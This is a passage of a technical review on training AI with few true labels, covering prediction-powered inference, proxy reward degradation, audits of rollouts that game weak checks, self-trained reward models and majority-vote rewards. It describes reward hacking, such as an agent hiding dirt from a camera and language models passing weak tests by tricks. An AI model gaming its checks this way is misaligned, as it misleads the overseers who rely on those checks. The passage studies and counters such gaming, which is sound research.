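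The correction also covers the other variables in the treatment regression. If $X$ stands for those variables, $Y$ for the true outcome and $\bar\mu$ for the corrected prediction, refitting enforces

$$\mathbb{E}[X\,(Y - \bar\mu)] = 0.$$

Least squares uses the outcomes only through their average product with $X$, so replacing $Y$ with $\bar\mu$ leaves the estimates unchanged in large samples. A poor imputation model makes the estimates less precise but doesn't change the values they converge to. Sonabend-W and colleagues prove this, and also that with a slightly extended refitting step the estimates are at least as precise as those from the reviewed patients alone. Both results hold as the samples grow and require the reviewed patients to be a random sample, which a hospital can ensure by drawing charts at random.

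To estimate how well the resulting rule would work, they start from the regressions' prediction and correct it using patients whose doctors happened to follow the rule. If doctors gave drug B to only a quarter of a certain kind of patient, each of those who got it counts four times in the correction. The estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning it converges to the right value if either the regressions or the estimated treatment probabilities are correct.

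### What the surrogates added

In simulations with 135 reviewed and 1,272 unreviewed patients, using both groups gave standard errors for the treatment effects that were 36% to 42% lower than using the reviewed patients alone. Matching this with reviews alone would take about 2.5 to 3 times as many reviewed patients. The advantage persisted when the researchers deliberately used wrong regression models. Standard errors for the value of the rule fell less, by 2% to 21%.

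In simulations built to resemble the hospital data, the standard error of one coefficient, the effect of the first outcome on the second, rose from 0.10 to 0.15. The guarantee about precision applies to large samples, and 135 reviews are few for a problem with dozens of coefficients.

The real data came from patients with inflammatory bowel disease in the Boston area who took infliximab or adalimumab. Staff had reviewed the charts of 135 patients for the response at 6 and 12 months, and another 1,272 patients had only surrogates. Using both groups roughly halved the standard errors and made 17 of the 37 regression coefficients statistically significant, compared with 4 from the reviewed charts alone. About 2 would be significant by chance. One of the 17 indicates that the benefit of adalimumab in the first stage declines with age. The significance of some of the 17 may be overstated, since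 a few of the nominal 95% confidence intervals in similar simulations contained the true value only about 88% of the time.

The data can't show whether the resulting treatment rule is better than the one learned from the reviewed charts alone. Its estimated value was 0.87 (standard error 0.40), compared with 0.85 (standard error 0.49) for the rule from the reviewed charts. That difference of 0.02 is no evidence for Sonabend-W and colleagues' description of the reviewed-chart rule as far from optimal. Both estimates also assume that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choice of drug.

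### The correction in its simplest form

The same idea works for any average. *Prediction-powered inference*, as *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it, takes the average proxy score over many episodes and adds the average error of the proxy on the reviewed ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde p_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - p_i).$$

Here $\tilde p_j$ is the proxy score of the $j$th of $N$ unreviewed episodes, and $R_i$ and $p_i$ are the true reward and proxy score of the $i$th of $n$ reviewed episodes. Suppose the camera averages 7.4 over the unreviewed evenings, and on the reviewed evenings the inspector averages 6.1 and the camera 7.2. The estimate is then 7.4 + (6.1 − 7.2) = 6.3. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the camera is, provided the reviewed evenings are a random sample.

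How precise it is depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores. If both have variance 1, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With 100 reviews, 10,000 proxy scores and $\rho = 0.9$, the variance is 0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0021, compared with 0.01 from the reviews alone. With $\rho = 0.5$, it is 0.0101, so adding the camera's scores doesn't reduce the variance.

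The loss at low correlation comes from giving the proxy full weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every proxy score by a weight $\lambda$. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as one from the reviews alone. The table shows both versions for 100 reviews and 10,000 proxy scores.

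| Correlation | Variance, full weight | Variance, best weight | Equivalent number of reviews at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 505 |
| 0.7 | 0.0061 | 0.0051 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 0.0101 | 0.0075 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 0.0141 | 0.0091 | 110 |

Even with unlimited proxy scores, 100 reviews at a correlation of 0.9 are never worth more than about 526.

This correction is hard to use for training, partly because it corrects an average and gives little information about any one episode. If the robot's engineers subtract 1.1 from the camera's score every evening, the policy-gradient baseline also falls by 1.1 and the updates stay the same. Sonabend-W and colleagues avoid this by letting the correction vary with the patient and the drug. For the office, the correction would have to differ between evenings when dirt was hidden and evenings when it was removed.

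The other difficulty is that the policy changes during training, so earlier reviews describe an outdated version of it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these corrections to AI evaluation assumes that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, though some newer methods relax this assumption.

### How training spoils a proxy

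A proxy that tracks the true reward well at the start of training tends to track it worse later, because training changes which episodes occur. For example, a camera and an inspector might both give 9 to a clean office and 2 to a dirty one, but the camera also gives 9 when the dirt is under the rug. If the agent learns to hide dirt there, the two scores will agree less often.

| | Early in training | Later |
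|---|---|---|
| Evenings with a clean office | 50% | 60% |
| Evenings with visible dirt | 49% | 5% |
| Evenings with hidden dirt | 1% | 35% |
| Average camera score | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Average true reward | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The camera works as before. Evenings when both the camera and the inspector rate the result as bad are now rare, and evenings when the camera is wrong are much more common, because both changes raise the camera's score.

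With enough training the true reward can fall as well. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for language models. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, and optimized a language model against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and then declined. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the result, the true reward follows

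$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it trained on. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for instance, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5 and is back to its starting level at $d \approx 12$. The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

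More labels push the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the training allows. In their theoretical model, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37% if 1% of the compared responses are relevant to any given prompt. Moving the policy further than $\log M$ supports brings no more true reward and risks losing some.

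The formula fits their data closely, but it concerns comparisons that researchers collected once, before optimization, from a model standing in for a person. It also assumes that the comparisons were chosen without knowing where the optimization would lead. The result is a reason to prefer reviews of the policy's current behavior, which are a different kind of data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the true reward fell more when the proxy had trained on fewer or noisier examples.

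### Does a random 1% of reviews stop the hiding?

Suppose the robot hides dirt on 5% of evenings and the inspector reviews a random 1% of evenings. The inspector then reviews an evening with hidden dirt only once in 2,000 evenings on average, so the first discovery takes about 2,000 evenings. By then the robot has hidden dirt about 100 times and earned a reward from the camera each time. Training would probably make the robot hide dirt more often over that period, so the inspector would catch it sooner, but the habit would be stronger.

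The effect of that discovery depends on whether it changes the scores of other evenings. Suppose the baseline is 8 and the review changes only the reviewed evening's reward, from 9 to 2. The 99 undiscovered evenings each have a multiplier of +1 and the discovered one has −6, for a total of +93, so the robot learns to hide more dirt. With these numbers, the inspector would have to review more than one in seven hiding evenings for the robot to learn to hide less. If a reward predictor instead uses the discovery to learn that evenings with dirt under the rug should score about 2, all 100 multipliers become negative. The 2016 argument relies on this generalization.

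The camera's own record can't replace the reviews. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for language models that train on automatic checks, such as tests for a program. The training record contains only the check's verdicts, so it is identical whether every answer that passes is correct or 30% of the passing answers are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases. They also prove that no change to training based on this record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. In practice engineers can also read the answers, but that is already a kind of review. Moya and colleagues show that a correction based on audits, which reveal whether particular answers are correct, can reduce wrong answers without losing correct ones if it is strong enough to outweigh the check's effect on training.

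### An experiment with a limited budget of strong checks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the rug argument so far in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained two small language models, one on programming problems and one on arithmetic puzzles. A weak check assigned a reward to every rollout (one complete answer), and a strong check could tell which of the passing rollouts really solved the task. The models were already gaming the weak check in about a quarter of their rollouts when training began. Training ran for 40 steps, with strong checks on roughly 30% of the passing rollouts.

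They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the model writes several rollouts for each question and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. In the programming task, a pass earned 3.5 and a well-formed failure earned 0.5. If four rollouts in a group of 16 pass by gaming the check and the other twelve are well-formed failures, the average reward is 1.25. The gaming rollouts are 2.25 above that average, so training reinforces them.

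When a rollout is caught gaming, Li and colleagues set its reward to −2.5, as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. If all four gaming rollouts in the group are caught, the average reward becomes −0.25 and those four are 2.25 below it, so the update is the exact reverse of the one they would have caused if uncaught. Giving them the 0.5 they deserved would make every reward in the group equal, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

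The choice of rollouts to check matters just as much. If 14 of 16 rollouts pass, each pass is only 0.375 above the group's average, so catching a false one changes little. If only two pass, each is 2.6 above it. LB therefore checks whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes.

On the programming problems, LB reduced gaming to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, checking groups in random order left 36% to 52% of rollouts gaming the check at the end, and checking individual rollouts at random left 46% to 56%. LB also used about half as many strong checks, because its budget shrinks as fewer rollouts pass. Random checks failed because they still left gaming with a higher expected reward than an honest failure. In a group where every pass is a trick, checking a third of the passes lowers the expected reward for gaming from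 3.5 to 1.5, but an honest failure earns only 0.5, so random checks would have to cover more than half of the passes to make gaming the worse option.

Checking at random can work if the penalty grows as checks become rarer. This is the episode-level counterpart of the correction for averages. On the arithmetic puzzles, with 28% of passes checked, a caught rollout received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 ≈ −5.9, which keeps the expected reward the same as if every pass were checked. Gaming fell, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points below LB's. A run that checked every pass came within about two points of LB, so the lost accuracy came from noise. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread, and a single −5.9 makes all the other rollouts in its group look good, including the tricks that nobody caught. At a review rate of 1%, a caught rollout would receive about −199.

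These results support part of the rug argument. Occasional true rewards reduced gaming even after the habit had formed. However, the budget was about 30 times the 1% in the 2016 example, the study assumed the strong check made no mistakes, and giving the caught rollouts their true reward was not enough. Li and colleagues also changed only the rewards of the rollouts they checked. They did not train a predictor to recognize the trick in other rollouts, so the part of the 2016 proposal that would make 1% sufficient remains untested.

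### When to spend the reviews

A designer with a fixed budget can mix expert reviews with proxy scores throughout training, train on the proxy first and save the reviews for the end, or spread the reviews out to keep the reward signal up to date.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measured the trade-off between label quantity and quality for language models that learn to answer yes-or-no questions. Mallen and Belrose assumed that an accurate label cost \$1 and a less reliable one from a small model cost \$0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the accurate ones, and looked for the best way to split each budget between the two.

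| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Combining cheap and accurate labels helped only at intermediate budgets. With very little money, there were too few accurate labels to train on, and with a lot of money, there was no reason to buy cheap ones. At \$257, making 90% of the labels cheap meant buying roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, so about half the money still went to accurate labels. Using the accurate labels on the questions the model was least sure about gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the noise.

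Classification is a favorable case for using the true labels last, because a classifier's mistakes don't change which questions it gets. A robot that practices for months on the camera's score may have a firm habit of hiding dirt by the time the inspector's reviews begin. Li and colleagues followed this schedule, and in the programming task they trained on the proxy check alone for 80 steps before the strong checks began. Their results show that later reviews can undo such a habit, at least when the reviews are well targeted and plentiful. The order matters more when the damage can't be undone, such as when the robot throws away a phone.

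Reviewing throughout training avoids the long unsupervised stretch. The 2017 Pong agents needed new labels as their play changed, and Xiaomi also reviewed throughout training, on a much larger scale, with a recent language model. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers audited rollouts, repaired the tasks whose checks the model had learned to game, and gave zero reward to rollouts confirmed as gaming. They report that confirmed gaming stayed below 2% of rollouts, but this figure has no comparison run and excludes any gaming the audits missed. No published experiment seems to compare the three schedules on the same task.

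The formula for averages gives a hint about how to spread reviews over training. If a review costs as much as 1,000 episodes, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is about one review for every 65 camera scores when the correlation between the two is 0.9, and one for every 18 when it is 0.5. Since training tends to lower the correlation, the rate of reviews should rise as training goes on. The 2017 preference experiments instead asked for fewer labels over time. They aren't directly comparable, because their labels took only a few seconds each and they had no separate proxy score that could become less reliable. Still, a designer who relies on a proxy has good reason to save some reviews for late in training.

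## Reward models for language models trained on their own labels

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, much as the 2017 agents learned from pairs of clips. A pair of clips took three to five seconds to judge, but *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) puts an expert comparison of responses at 5 to 10 minutes and \$10 to \$30. Unlabeled responses cost very little, because a language model can write any number of them. In *self-training*, the reward model therefore also trains on pseudo-labels that it assigns to these responses.

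### The loop

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, call their version SSRM. For two of the three models they tested, the reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and answers with one of those letters. The probability it gives to its answer serves as its confidence. Training goes as follows:

1. Fit the reward model to the labeled pairs.
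2. Let it label every unlabeled pair.
3. Keep the pairs on which its confidence is at least 0.8.
4. Train again on the labeled pairs plus the kept ones, starting from the original language model.
5. Return to step 2, for three rounds in total.

Each round assigns all the pseudo-labels anew, so a wrong label from the first round can disappear in the second.

He and colleagues used 700,000 pairs from eight public collections and treated the existing labels as the truth. They hid the labels of three quarters of the pairs from Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, and of fifteen sixteenths from the larger Llama3-8B, so the "small" labeled sets contained 175,000 and 43,750 pairs. The third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they trained it only on unlabeled pairs, which came from a different collection.

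The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Untrained | Labeled share only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 1/4 labeled | 48.3 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3-8B, 1/16 labeled | 52.0 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
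| PairRM, none labeled | 58.0 | – | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | – |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap to the fully labeled model for Gemma and 88% for Llama. He and colleagues also trained Llama on a quarter of the labels without self-training, and it reached 83.7%. For Llama, pseudo-labels helped about as much as quadrupling the labels. But the other three quarters of the labels added only 2.5 points, so He and colleagues chose the smaller share for Llama's self-training. A harder benchmark might show a larger gap between true labels and pseudo-labels.

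The 0.8 threshold is useful only if confidence tracks accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs for which it reports 80% confidence. After training on the labeled share of its data, Gemma was underconfident in the middle range of probabilities. After three rounds, its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. He and colleagues don't plot the fully labeled model, so it is unclear whether true labels would have given better calibration.

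### Why a model can learn from its own labels

He and colleagues note that a model trained on all of its own labels would be no better than before. Training on only the confident labels can help because the unlabeled pairs contain information.

Suppose human labels have taught a reward model that a correct final answer beats a wrong one. The model then labels 2,000 unlabeled pairs of math responses in which it can identify the correct answer. In 1,400 of these pairs the better response also checks its own arithmetic, and in 200 only the worse response does. By training on these labels, the model learns that checking goes with quality. It can then use checking to compare two proofs, which have no final answer, even though no person labeled a pair to teach it this.

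If the better response was also longer in 1,400 of the pairs, the same process teaches the model to prefer length, and it will misjudge questions that deserve a short answer. RewardBench has one chat category that tends to favor long responses and a harder one that tends to favor simple ones. On the harder category, Gemma scored 36.0% before self-training and 35.7% after it, both worse than guessing. Gemma trained on fully labeled data scored only 37.5%, so self-training neither caused nor removed this bias. Llama improved from 40.8% to 59.2%.

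*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives a formal condition, called *expansion*, for self-training to succeed. Two examples are neighbors if a small change, such as a rewording, turns one into the other. A class expands if the neighbors of any small set of its examples make up at least $c$ times as much of the class as the set itself, with $c > 1$, so no part of the class is cut off from the rest. According to the survey *Self-Training* (2022), the classes must also be well separated, and training must push the model to treat neighbors alike.

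In the extreme case, the model has to give every member of a connected class the same label. If 10% of the pseudo-labels in that class are wrong, the correct label contradicts only those 10%, while the wrong label contradicts the other 90%, so the best fit corrects every error. But if 70% of the pseudo-labels in an isolated group of pairs are wrong, the best fit mislabels the whole group. SSRM doesn't explicitly train for agreement between neighbors, so the theorem explains why it could work but doesn't guarantee that it does.

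### How confident errors spread

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human pairs and adds 9,000 pseudo-labeled pairs at 80% accuracy. This brings 1,800 wrong labels into training, or 18% of the combined set. A higher threshold removes many wrong labels along with some correct ones. If errors were random, $n$ labels with accuracy $a$ would be worth roughly $n(2a-1)^2$ correct ones, because wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. With plausible numbers for the same 9,000 pairs:

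| Confidence threshold | Pairs kept | Accuracy | Wrong labels | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 80% | 1,800 | 3,240 |
| 0.8 | 6,000 | 90% | 600 | 3,840 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 98% | 40 | 1,843 |

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, found a similar peak. They trained a reward model on a million labeled pairs, then ran three rounds of self-training with 750,000 unlabeled pairs in each. Keeping the 500,000 pairs per round that the model labeled most confidently worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000.

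However, the model's errors aren't random. Suppose all 600 wrong labels in the middle row fall among 800 kept pairs in which the shorter response is better. The 1,000 human-labeled pairs include about 130 more of this kind, all labeled correctly. The new model then trains on 600 of these pairs with labels that favor the longer response and about 330 with labels that favor the shorter one. This makes it more likely to prefer the longer response confidently, so more of these pairs can pass the threshold with the wrong label in the next round.

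Human labels also make up a shrinking share of the training set. For Llama in SSRM, that share fell from 100% to 46% in the first round, 15% in the second and 12% in the third. He and colleagues acknowledge that a weak initial model could propagate its errors. They expect the threshold to limit this substantially, but like SURF's, it keeps confident errors.

### Preference optimization without a reward model

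Some methods train a language model on comparisons directly, by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Lee and colleagues extend this approach to single responses that nobody has compared with anything, and call their method SSPO. The language model's own probabilities supply the score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

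$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

SSPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by a constant $\beta$. It then finds the threshold that separates the preferred and rejected responses in the labeled pairs with the fewest errors. If the preferred scores cluster around −0.8 and the rejected ones around −1.2, with equal spread, the threshold is −1.0. An unpaired response with a score of −0.7 then counts as preferred, and training makes it more probable. At first only the labeled pairs count, but their weight gradually falls toward their share of the data, which is about 3% for 611 labeled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses.

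With 611 pairs, SSPO gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges responses against a reference model's. The best alternative method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. On Llama3-8B with 611 pairs, SSPO scored 14.8% and SSRM scored 14.9%.

SSPO's pseudo-labels have a built-in confirmation bias, since a response counts as good when the model already assigns it a high probability. The labeled pairs are the main protection, because they set the threshold and dominate early training. But in one of Lee and colleagues' own tests, the task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, and the researchers reversed half of the labels. The labels therefore carried no information about the right choice, yet SSPO reached 56% accuracy with 100 labeled pairs and 76% with 10. The 76%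 is hard to explain, because something other than the labels must have produced it.

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) identify another weakness of a single threshold. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, so that level can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one prompt's responses score 101 and 100 and another's score 1 and 0. Both rankings may be right, but a threshold of 50 would label both of the first prompt's responses good and both of the second's bad. Xu and colleagues add a penalty on the square of each labeled pair's average score, which pulls that average toward zero. In the example, centering the scores at zero would move both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0 would then sort all four responses correctly.

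They tested the penalty in reward models that learn individual users' preferences from 50 to 150 comparisons per user, plus a shared pool of unlabeled responses. For users in the original training set, adding pseudo-labels without the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. With the penalty, pseudo-labels raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty hardly changed accuracy when the model trained only on true labels, so the drop without it came from the pseudo-labels. In another test, the gain from unlabeled responses shrank from 3.2 points to 0.7 when all of them came from language models that had written none of the labeled responses.

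### Catching bad pseudo-labels

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels a pair of responses by adding the average of the reward model's current judgments to the average of its past pseudo-labels for that pair. Suppose the model judges a pair eight times and prefers the first response five times. Counting the first response as −1 and the second as +1, the average is −0.25. If its four earlier pseudo-labels for the pair were +1, +1, +1 and −1, their average is +0.5. The sum is positive, so the new pseudo-label favors the second response. If the sum is zero, the method ignores the pair.

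With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and training on a majority vote among current judgments gave 71.7%. Liang and colleagues attribute the majority-vote result to pseudo-labels becoming more biased late in training. Without the memory of earlier labels, the method's accuracy fell to 70.4%. They used human labels to remove the training pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times, although they describe the method as free of human annotation.

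Other methods correct labels or reduce their influence:

- *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) trains process reward models. It first filters out labels that look too generous, then revises a label over several rounds if the model strongly disagrees with it. This assumes that most labels are already right, so that a strong disagreement usually means a bad label.
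- *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns how much weight to give each noisy label. Its guide is that the model should judge a pair the same way after a rewording that preserves the meaning.

These checks can all catch mistakes that a model makes inconsistently. A model that consistently prefers the longer response will agree with its past judgments, and usually with its judgments of reworded text. Finding that kind of error requires new labels from outside the training loop.

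### What the human labels contribute

Some methods use no human comparisons for the task. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model writes several responses, scores them following a written instruction, and trains on its own rankings. Its judging improved along with its responses, but according to the paper, the improvement will probably level off in realistic settings. *CREAM* (2024) reports that gains can shrink after several rounds with small models, possibly because bias accumulates in the scores. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) measured such a bias in GPT-4 and Gemini, whose ratings of their own text rose faster than its measured quality as they repeatedly revised it. A variant described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also trains the judge by having the model rate its own evaluations, because a judge that stays the same limits the training loop.

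Labels from people matter most when the model is initially poor at judging responses. The untrained Llama3-8B picked the better response 52% of the time. By the formula above, 9,000 pseudo-labels at that accuracy are equivalent to about 14 correct ones. After training on 43,750 true labels, the model's accuracy was 69%, which makes 9,000 pseudo-labels equivalent to about 1,300 correct ones. Qwen3-8B scored 71% before any reward training, on a different mix of benchmarks, so newer models may need far fewer labels from people to begin.

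*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), partly by researchers at Anthropic, trains a model on labels that the model generated itself, without outside supervision. The paper used a reward model trained this way to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, this assistant matched one whose reward model had learned from high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used the same procedure to generate 4,000 starting labels, then trained a reward model on them to label the remaining data. The final reward model agreed with the benchmark's moral judgments 71% to 75% of the time, close to the rate for a model trained on human labels.

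Agreement among a model's own judgments can't show whose preferences it should follow, because two users can want opposite things from the same prompt and each be consistent. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a general reward model predicted new users' choices 76.9% of the time. PerSPL reached 81.0% with 12 comparisons from each new user, though results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs.

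### From benchmark scores to better policies

He et al. labeled the same pairs with their Gemma reward model before and after self-training, then trained a new Gemma-2B on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 rated the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with scores up to 10. The untrained policy scored 1.41, the policy trained on labels from the original reward model scored 1.76, and the one trained on labels from the self-trained reward model scored 2.29. The better reward model produced a better policy, but all three scores are low, and the paper did not include a comparison with a reward model trained on fully labeled data.

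Lee and colleagues found worse results when they used SSRM as a baseline. With 611 labeled pairs, their SSRM-trained Mistral scored 5.4 on MT-Bench, while plain DPO on the same pairs scored 7.6. On Llama3-8B, the scores were 6.2 and 8.0. They may have tuned SSRM less because it was a competitor's method, and they used far fewer pairs than the 43,750 that He and colleagues used. The result still means that a policy can end up worse with extra pseudo-labels than without them.

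Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that gains in the reward model can carry over to the policy. A policy trained with their GRAM-R² reward model won 15.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.6% for a policy whose reward model had learned from the same million labels without self-training. The improvement probably came mainly from the explanations GRAM-R² learns to write before each judgment, rather than from the pseudo-labels. On RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, the full version scored 85.7%, a version without explanations 80.4%, and the model without self-training 79.2%.

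Reward-model benchmarks are generally a weak guide to the resulting policies:

- *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between reward models' accuracy on one benchmark and the performance of the policies trained with them. A score that also took the reasoning behind each judgment into account had a correlation of 0.95.
- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an established multilingual benchmark had no significant relationship with policy quality, but accuracy on the authors' own benchmark did.
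- In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of eight reward models had accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%, while the policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate reward model produced the best policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to distribution shift as a reason, because a reward model in training scores the current policy's responses, not the benchmark's. The pseudo-labeled pairs in SSRM also came from existing collections, so the confidence that qualified them for training is weak evidence of the reward model's accuracy on a new policy's responses. A developer could measure that accuracy by asking people to compare a few hundred of those responses.

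## Training reasoning models when few questions have answers

A math problem with a known answer needs no reward model, because a program can compare a rollout's final answer with the answer key. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses this comparison as the reward, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Answer keys are scarce because somebody has to work out each answer, and in fields such as medicine and finance that takes an expert. Questions without answers are much easier to obtain. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2025) trains language models on a small set of questions with answers and a larger set without.

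### A majority vote in place of a key

An unlabeled question needs a substitute reward. Majority voting, which the CARE method also used, takes the model's most common answer as a pseudo-label and gives 1 to every rollout that agrees with it. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for a question whose correct answer is 40. The group's average reward, which GRPO subtracts from each rollout's reward, is 0.375 with the key and 0.5 with the vote:

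| Final answer | Rollouts | Difference from average, using the key | Difference from average, using the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (correct) | 3 | +0.625 | −0.5 |
| 48 | 4 | −0.375 | +0.5 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.375 | −0.5 |

Training on the vote makes the correct answer less likely and 48, the most popular wrong answer, more likely, so 48 will probably win by more next time. Once all eight rollouts give 48, every reward equals the average, so the question stops affecting training and the model keeps its wrong answer.

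Voting reinforces whatever answer the model already prefers. If two answers compete and each of seven rollouts is correct with probability 0.6, the vote picks the correct answer 71% of the time. This rises to 97% at probability 0.8, but falls to 29% at 0.4 and 3% at 0.2. A model that usually answers most questions correctly can therefore improve for a while, because voting reinforces its correct answers more than its mistakes. Reward models trained on their own labels amplify errors in a similar way, but here the policy supplies both the answers and the grades.

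Other label-free rewards measure how confident the model is in its own text, so they have the same weakness. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without labels, its accuracy collapsed within tens of training steps.

Using the answer key for labeled questions and a label-free reward for the rest helped very little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the main model in the experiments, averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 1,000 labeled questions. Adding 3,000 unlabeled questions gave 39.2% with majority voting and 40.0% with the best of four label-free rewards. Random true answers didn't help in the CARE experiments either.

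### Choosing questions by how the model learns them

TraPO keeps the majority vote but trains only on unlabeled questions that the model seems to be learning in the same way as the labeled ones. It works as follows:

1. In each pass through the data, the model writes eight rollouts per question.
2. The program records the question's *pass rate*, the share of rollouts with the right answer. For an unlabeled question, the majority answer counts as right.
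3. For the first few passes, the model trains only on labeled questions while the program collects pass rates for all of them.
4. The program then compares each unlabeled question's sequence of pass rates with the average sequence of the labeled questions.
5. The model trains on an unlabeled question if it is among the 10% most similar or if its similarity exceeds a threshold. The sequences of accepted questions join the average.

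The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions:

$$\text{sim}(u, r) = \frac{\sum_t u_t r_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t r_t^2}}.$$

Suppose the labeled average over three passes is $r = (0.3, 0.4, 0.5)$ and an unlabeled question has $u = (0.25, 0.5, 0.5)$. The numerator of the cosine similarity is $0.075 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.525$. The lengths of $r$ and $u$ are about 0.71 and 0.75, and their product is about 0.53, so the similarity is $0.525 / 0.53 \approx 0.99$.

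Cosine similarity ignores the overall level of agreement, which is a problem here. A question that the model answers the same wrong way every time has the sequence (1, 1, 1), and its similarity to $r$ is 0.98, almost as high. A question on which agreement falls, with (1, 0.5, 0.25), still gets 0.77. The lowest value any question could get in this example is 0.57, because the majority answer among eight rollouts always has a share of at least one eighth.

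The experiments used thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, at which the printed formula would select nearly every unlabeled question. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 should select the same questions as each other unless the labeled average rises more than fivefold during training, yet Yang and colleagues report 39.4% accuracy at 0.1 and 41.9% at 0.3. Either their program doesn't follow the printed formula or accuracy varies a lot between runs.

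There is better evidence that the ranking is useful. When the researchers accepted exactly 30% of the unlabeled questions, TraPO's choice gave 41.8%, compared with 39.7% for a random choice and 40.2% and 40.5% for two choices based on the model's confidence. The 10% of questions most similar to the labeled average also had accuracy over 40 points higher than the least similar 10%. That check is partly circular because it used true pass rates, which determine both the similarity and the accuracy, but the relationship remained strong with pass rates from voting.

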